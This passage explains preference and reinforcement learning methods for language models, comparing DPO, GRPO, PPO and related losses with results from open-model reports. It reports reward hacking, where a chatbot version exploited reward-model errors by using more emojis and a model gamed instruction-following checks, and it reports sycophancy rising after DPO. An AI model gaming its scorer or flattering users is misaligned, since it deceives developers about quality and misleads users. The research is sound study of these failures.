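Comparisons gave the developers more control over the data, because they could discard pairs whose responses differed too much in length or number of emojis. This made the reward model less likely to score responses on style rather than quality. Seven of the eight versions they released to the public increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on their measure of engagement depth.

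Version 12 was the exception. A reward model trained on comparisons from user conversations scored its responses higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but the depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. Version 12 also used far more emojis. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and they now aim for a win rate of about 60%. This reward hacking closely resembled what Han and colleagues found with hearts, even though the reward model was trained on comparisons.

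Trained annotators have one advantage over users that doesn't depend on the form of their feedback. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tactics that work on annotators in general. A deployed chatbot can adapt to the user's messages and sometimes a stored profile. It would still have this information if the user were asked for a comparison instead of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

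## Feedback produced on demand

A reward model, a language model acting as judge or a set of unit tests can score a response as soon as the policy generates it, whereas a thumbs-up depends on a user choosing to give one. A developer with such a scorer doesn't have to pick a method that fits an existing dataset. The policy can generate several responses to a prompt, and the developer can use their scores directly or convert them into pairs or labels. The main decision is then whether to train on stored responses or keep generating new ones, which takes far more compute.

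### Reward models, judges and checks

A reward model can score more responses than any annotation team could. *Apertus* (2025) describes a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative. Their developers used a reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 26 million preference pairs. For each of 380,537 prompts, they collected 11 responses from other models and 10 from their own fine-tuned model. They scored all of these responses, about 8 million in total, and kept two per prompt.

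The Apertus developers didn't trust a general reward model on politically or morally contested questions. For 72,698 such prompts, they gave Qwen3-32B a charter of 11 principles and asked it to rate each response from 1 to 9. They averaged the nine possible ratings, weighting each by the probability Qwen3-32B gave it, which produces decimal scores with few ties. In a test on responses that a model had deliberately made worse step by step, comparing pairs was slightly more accurate than rating each response. The developers rated all the responses and then compared the top ones. With 20 responses, rating all of them and comparing every pair among the best five takes 30 calls to the judge model, while comparing every pair among all 20 takes 190.

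Automatic checks suit tasks with verifiable answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes three. One compares a mathematical answer with the correct one, another runs a program against test cases, and a third checks whether a response follows the constraints in the prompt. A judge model scores responses in ordinary conversation from 0 to 1. The automatic checks can contain errors. For some of the programming data, a language model wrote the tests, and the developers kept a problem only if its reference solution passed more than 80% of them. They then deleted the tests that the solution had failed.

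Any scorer can be exploited once a policy trains against it. When the Olmo developers trained only on instruction-following checks, the model's score on those checks rose but its AlpacaEval score fell. Mixing several kinds of task prevented the fall. The model trained on the mixture earned lower rewards during training but did no worse on the final tests, which the developers interpret as a sign of less reward hacking.

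### Four programs, one of which passes

PPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimization) both sample responses from the current policy and score them. They then raise or lower each response's log-probability in proportion to its advantage, which is its score minus the expected score for that prompt. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the expected score, while GRPO estimates it by averaging the scores of a group of responses to the same prompt. To limit each update, both methods stop pushing a token's probability further once it has moved too far from its value when the response was sampled.

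Suppose the policy writes four programs for one problem, and only the first passes the tests. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25, so the advantages are +0.75 for the first program and −0.25 for each of the others.

Comparing each program with every program in the group, including itself, and averaging the differences gives the same numbers. The passing program beats the three others by 1 and ties with itself, for an average of 3/4. Each failed program loses to one by 1 and ties with three, including itself, for an average of −1/4. The group average therefore serves the same purpose as the second response in a DPO pair. Adding 10 to all four scores would leave the advantages unchanged, just as beta log Z(x) cancels when DPO subtracts one response's reward from the other's.

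The link with DPO is closer still. At the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are identical, the methods push on the four log-probabilities in these proportions:

| Method | Passing program | Each failed program | Sum of the four pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| DPO on the three pass–fail pairs | +3 | −1 | 0 |
| KTO with equal weights | +1 | −1 | −2 |

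GRPO and DPO push in the same direction and differ only in overall scale. They would also agree if three programs passed, and both would then push the failed program down three times as hard as they pushed each passing one up. The pushes sum to zero in both cases, so neither method directly raises or lowers all four responses together.

KTO's pushes add up to −2 because three of the four labels are undesirable. Giving desirable examples a weight of 3 would bring the sum to zero for this problem, but on an easier problem with three passes, the same weight would produce a sum of +8. One weight for a whole dataset can't balance every prompt, whereas GRPO uses each group's own average.

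After the first step, offline DPO keeps training on the same programs, and its updates weaken as the margins grow. GRPO instead discards those programs and samples new ones from the updated policy.

If every program in a group passes, or every one fails, all the advantages are zero and GRPO learns nothing from the group. DPO can't use it either, because it contains no pass–fail pairs. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, only about 4% of groups of four will contain both a pass and a failure. The Olmo developers dropped groups with uniform results and sampled more prompts to fill each batch. For their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, they also generated eight responses to each prompt beforehand and removed the prompts on which more than five passed.

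The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In a group of eight responses, a passing response then has an advantage of 2.6 if only one response passes and 1 if half do. Without the division, these advantages are 0.875 and 0.5. The Olmo developers left the division out because it gives extra weight to problems that are very hard or very easy.

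### Why fresh responses make the level less important

When DRO trains on stored responses, an error in a prompt's estimated value biases the policy. When the current policy generates the responses, such an error only adds noise, so PPO and GRPO can use a rough estimate of each prompt's average reward. The error changes the weight of every response to that prompt in the update by the same amount. Because the policy's probabilities must sum to one, the effects of these equal changes cancel out on average when the responses are sampled from that policy.

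Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, tested four ways of handling the level. Every method sampled fresh responses to 7,500 competition maths questions and received a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. These are the results for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, which scored 62.8% on MATH500 before training:

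| Method | What it subtracts | Training time | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | A critic's prediction | 20.5 hours | 74.4% |
| GRPO | The average of two responses' scores | 20.2 hours | 73.2% |
| REBEL | The other response's score | 14.7 hours | 74.6% |
| A*-PO | An estimate of beta log Z(x) | 11.0 hours | 76.2% |

The accuracies are close, given a standard error of about 2 points on a test of 500 problems. At 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the four methods finished within 1.2 points of one another. Their memory requirements differed much more. PPO's critic was as large as the policy, and REBEL used 99% of the available memory because it processed two responses at once.

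Brantley and colleagues' A*-PO is the only one of the four methods that estimates Z(x). Before training, it samples eight responses to each prompt from the reference model and computes the estimate from their scores. During training, it samples one response per prompt and minimises the same squared error as DRO, with this estimate in place of DRO's value network.

In practice, the estimate is far from the true beta log Z(x) because Brantley and colleagues set beta to 0.5 when estimating the term and to 0.001 when training the policy. If one of the eight responses is correct, the estimate is 0.29, but the right value for a beta of 0.001 is 0.998. The target log-ratio for a correct response is then about +706 nats instead of +2.1. No policy can come near such a target, so the estimate works much like GRPO's average. An error of this size would badly distort offline training, but A*-PO, which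 trains on fresh responses, still did as well as the other methods.

### Offline DPO, online DPO and reinforcement learning

Early comparisons favoured reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found that PPO beat DPO on every task they tried, including competitive programming. Ivison and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, measured smaller gaps, of up to 2.5% in maths and 1.2% in general use. Better preference data mattered more in their experiments, improving instruction-following and truthfulness by up to 8%. But PPO also uses a different loss from offline DPO, a separate reward model and fresh responses, so these comparisons don't show which of these differences helped.

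*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) summarises 2024 experiments by Tang and colleagues that directly compared online and offline training. Both eventually made models worse as the models drifted from the reference model, but the decline was steeper with offline training. The quality and coverage of the offline data did not convincingly explain the difference.

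Nguyen and colleagues trace it to the way DPO limits drift. Close to the reference model, DPO's loss approximately rewards a wider gap between two log-ratios and penalizes the square of that gap. When both responses are fresh samples, the penalty has the same average effect as a KL penalty. On stored responses, it stops resembling a KL penalty as the policy moves away from the reference model, and it can shift probability towards responses that nobody has judged.

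Their remedy weights each pair's loss by the product of the two responses' probability ratios (policy over reference), capped at a maximum. In the running example, log-ratios of +2 and −3 give the pair a weight of 0.37. After both fall by 10 nats, the weight is below one in a billion. Pairs that the policy would almost never write therefore have almost no effect on training. Nguyen and colleagues report less over-optimisation, particularly when beta is small, but the method can only discard outdated pairs, while online DPO replaces them.

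Online DPO samples two or more responses from the current policy, has a scorer compare them, and applies the ordinary DPO loss. In the version Kim and colleagues analyse, each round also uses the previous round's policy as its reference model. If every round reached its optimum, three rounds at a beta of 0.1 would end at the same policy as one round at 0.033. When this version is compared with offline DPO, some of the apparent benefit of fresh responses could therefore come from a weaker penalty on drift.

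Fresh sampling can find and reinforce a good response only if the policy generates it at least occasionally.

Reinforcement learning also does not give the best results on every measure of quality. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-7B with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on the same mixture of general and safety data. On prompts unlike the training data, DPO and KTO gave the most accurate answers. PPO and DPO were the safest, and PPO best combined brevity with useful alternatives when it refused a request. Generating new responses during training gave PPO no general advantage over DPO, though the ranking may not hold for current models because the base model dates from 2023.

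Together, these studies suggest that the choice of loss matters little when every method samples fresh responses and receives the same scores, at least on maths problems with a 0/1 check. Fresh responses matter more when training changes the policy a lot, because stored responses then become less representative of what it writes.

### What the developers of open models chose

Tülu 3, an earlier project from the Allen Institute, used GPT-4o to judge responses from a varied pool of models. The team turned the judgements into preference pairs, trained on them with a length-normalised form of DPO, and finished with reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the same order for the institute's next model family, with reinforcement learning on GSM8K, harder maths problems and prompts with checkable constraints. The 13-billion-parameter model then had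 two further rounds of reinforcement learning, one on GSM8K and one on the harder problems.

Preference training was the last stage of training for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face. Its developers used anchored preference optimisation, a family of methods that includes APO-Zero, which trailed DPO in Gorbatovski and colleagues' chat tests. *Olmo 3* cites SmolLM3 as a rare example of a reasoning model that had preference training, and as a precedent for pairing responses from a stronger and a weaker model.

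For Olmo 3 and Apertus, the developers' own reports give the amounts of feedback:

| Model and stage | Source of feedback | Form and amount | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, first stage | A rule that prefers Qwen3-32B's response to Qwen3-0.6B's | 200,000 pairs | DPO |
| Olmo 3 Think, second stage | Automatic checks and a judge model | Scores for fresh responses to 104,869 prompts | Modified GRPO |
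| Olmo 3 Instruct, first stage | The same rule, plus GPT-4.1 as judge | 259,922 pairs | DPO |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, second stage | Automatic checks and a judge model | Scores for fresh responses to 171,950 prompts | Modified GRPO |
| Apertus | A reward model, and a judge for contested topics | Scores for stored responses to 453,235 prompts | QRPO |

The Apertus developers had a scorer available at any time but still trained offline. They considered reinforcement learning expensive and sensitive to its settings, and they wanted to avoid DPO's tendency to make both responses in a pair less likely. Their ablation trained QRPO and DPO on the same responses. The two did about equally well at 8 billion parameters, and QRPO did better at 70 billion. Length normalisation improved both methods.

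QRPO's advantage at 70 billion parameters probably doesn't come from more detailed scores. For prompts on ordinary topics, the developers kept one response that scored higher than all ten of the fine-tuned model's own responses and another that scored below their 20th percentile. Nearly every quantile was therefore either 1 or at most 0.2, which adds little to the order of the pair that DPO already uses. The remaining difference is that QRPO sets a fixed target for each response. At the average length-adjusted beta of 0.03, the target is about +3.5 nats for the better response and −23 or lower for the worse one.

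Olmo 3 paired responses from a strong and a weak model because imitation no longer improved its reasoning model. Further SFT on Qwen3-32B's responses lowered the model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO with the same responses as chosen and Qwen3-0.6B's as rejected raised the average to 72.9. No judge had to compare the responses in each pair, because the method relies on the larger model usually answering better.

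The developers also tested both stages separately on the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The columns show the average over ten benchmarks, an instruction-following test and a programming test:

| Training | Average | IFEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 77.9 | 67.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 75.9 | 75.1 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 82.8 | 70.7 |
| SFT, DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 82.3 | 73.4 |

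Offline DPO did slightly better on average than reinforcement learning with fresh responses, though each score comes from a single run. The DPO pairs also included responses from a much stronger model, while reinforcement learning used only the policy's own, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using fresh responses. The different sources may also explain why the two stages combined well. Using both gained 4.0 points, close to the 4.4-point sum of their separate gains of 2.6 and 1.8. Reinforcement learning brought the clearest improvement in instruction-following, which one of its automatic checks rewards directly.

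The second stage took much more compute. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and 20 machines generated them while 8 did the training. Those 8 were still idle three-quarters of the time, waiting for data.

Developers can keep generating new training material from the same prompts. Olmo's developers later extended the 32-billion-parameter run from 750 steps to 2,300 and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. Its score rose from 47.6 to 68.1 on IFBench, an instruction-following test, and from 72.5 to 78.1 on the 2025 AIME maths competition. The developers saw no sign that progress had stopped. Chat quality fell, however. DPO had raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 69.1 to 78.6, but the score dropped to 74.2 in the first release and to 69.1, its level before DPO, after the longer run.

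Treating one model's responses as better than another's can also transfer habits that nobody meant to reward. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the rate of sycophantic agreement in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 more than doubled during DPO, and that later reinforcement learning did not undo this. The model was less sycophantic after training only on pairs judged by GPT-4.1 than after training only on pairs that matched a strong model's response with a weak model's.
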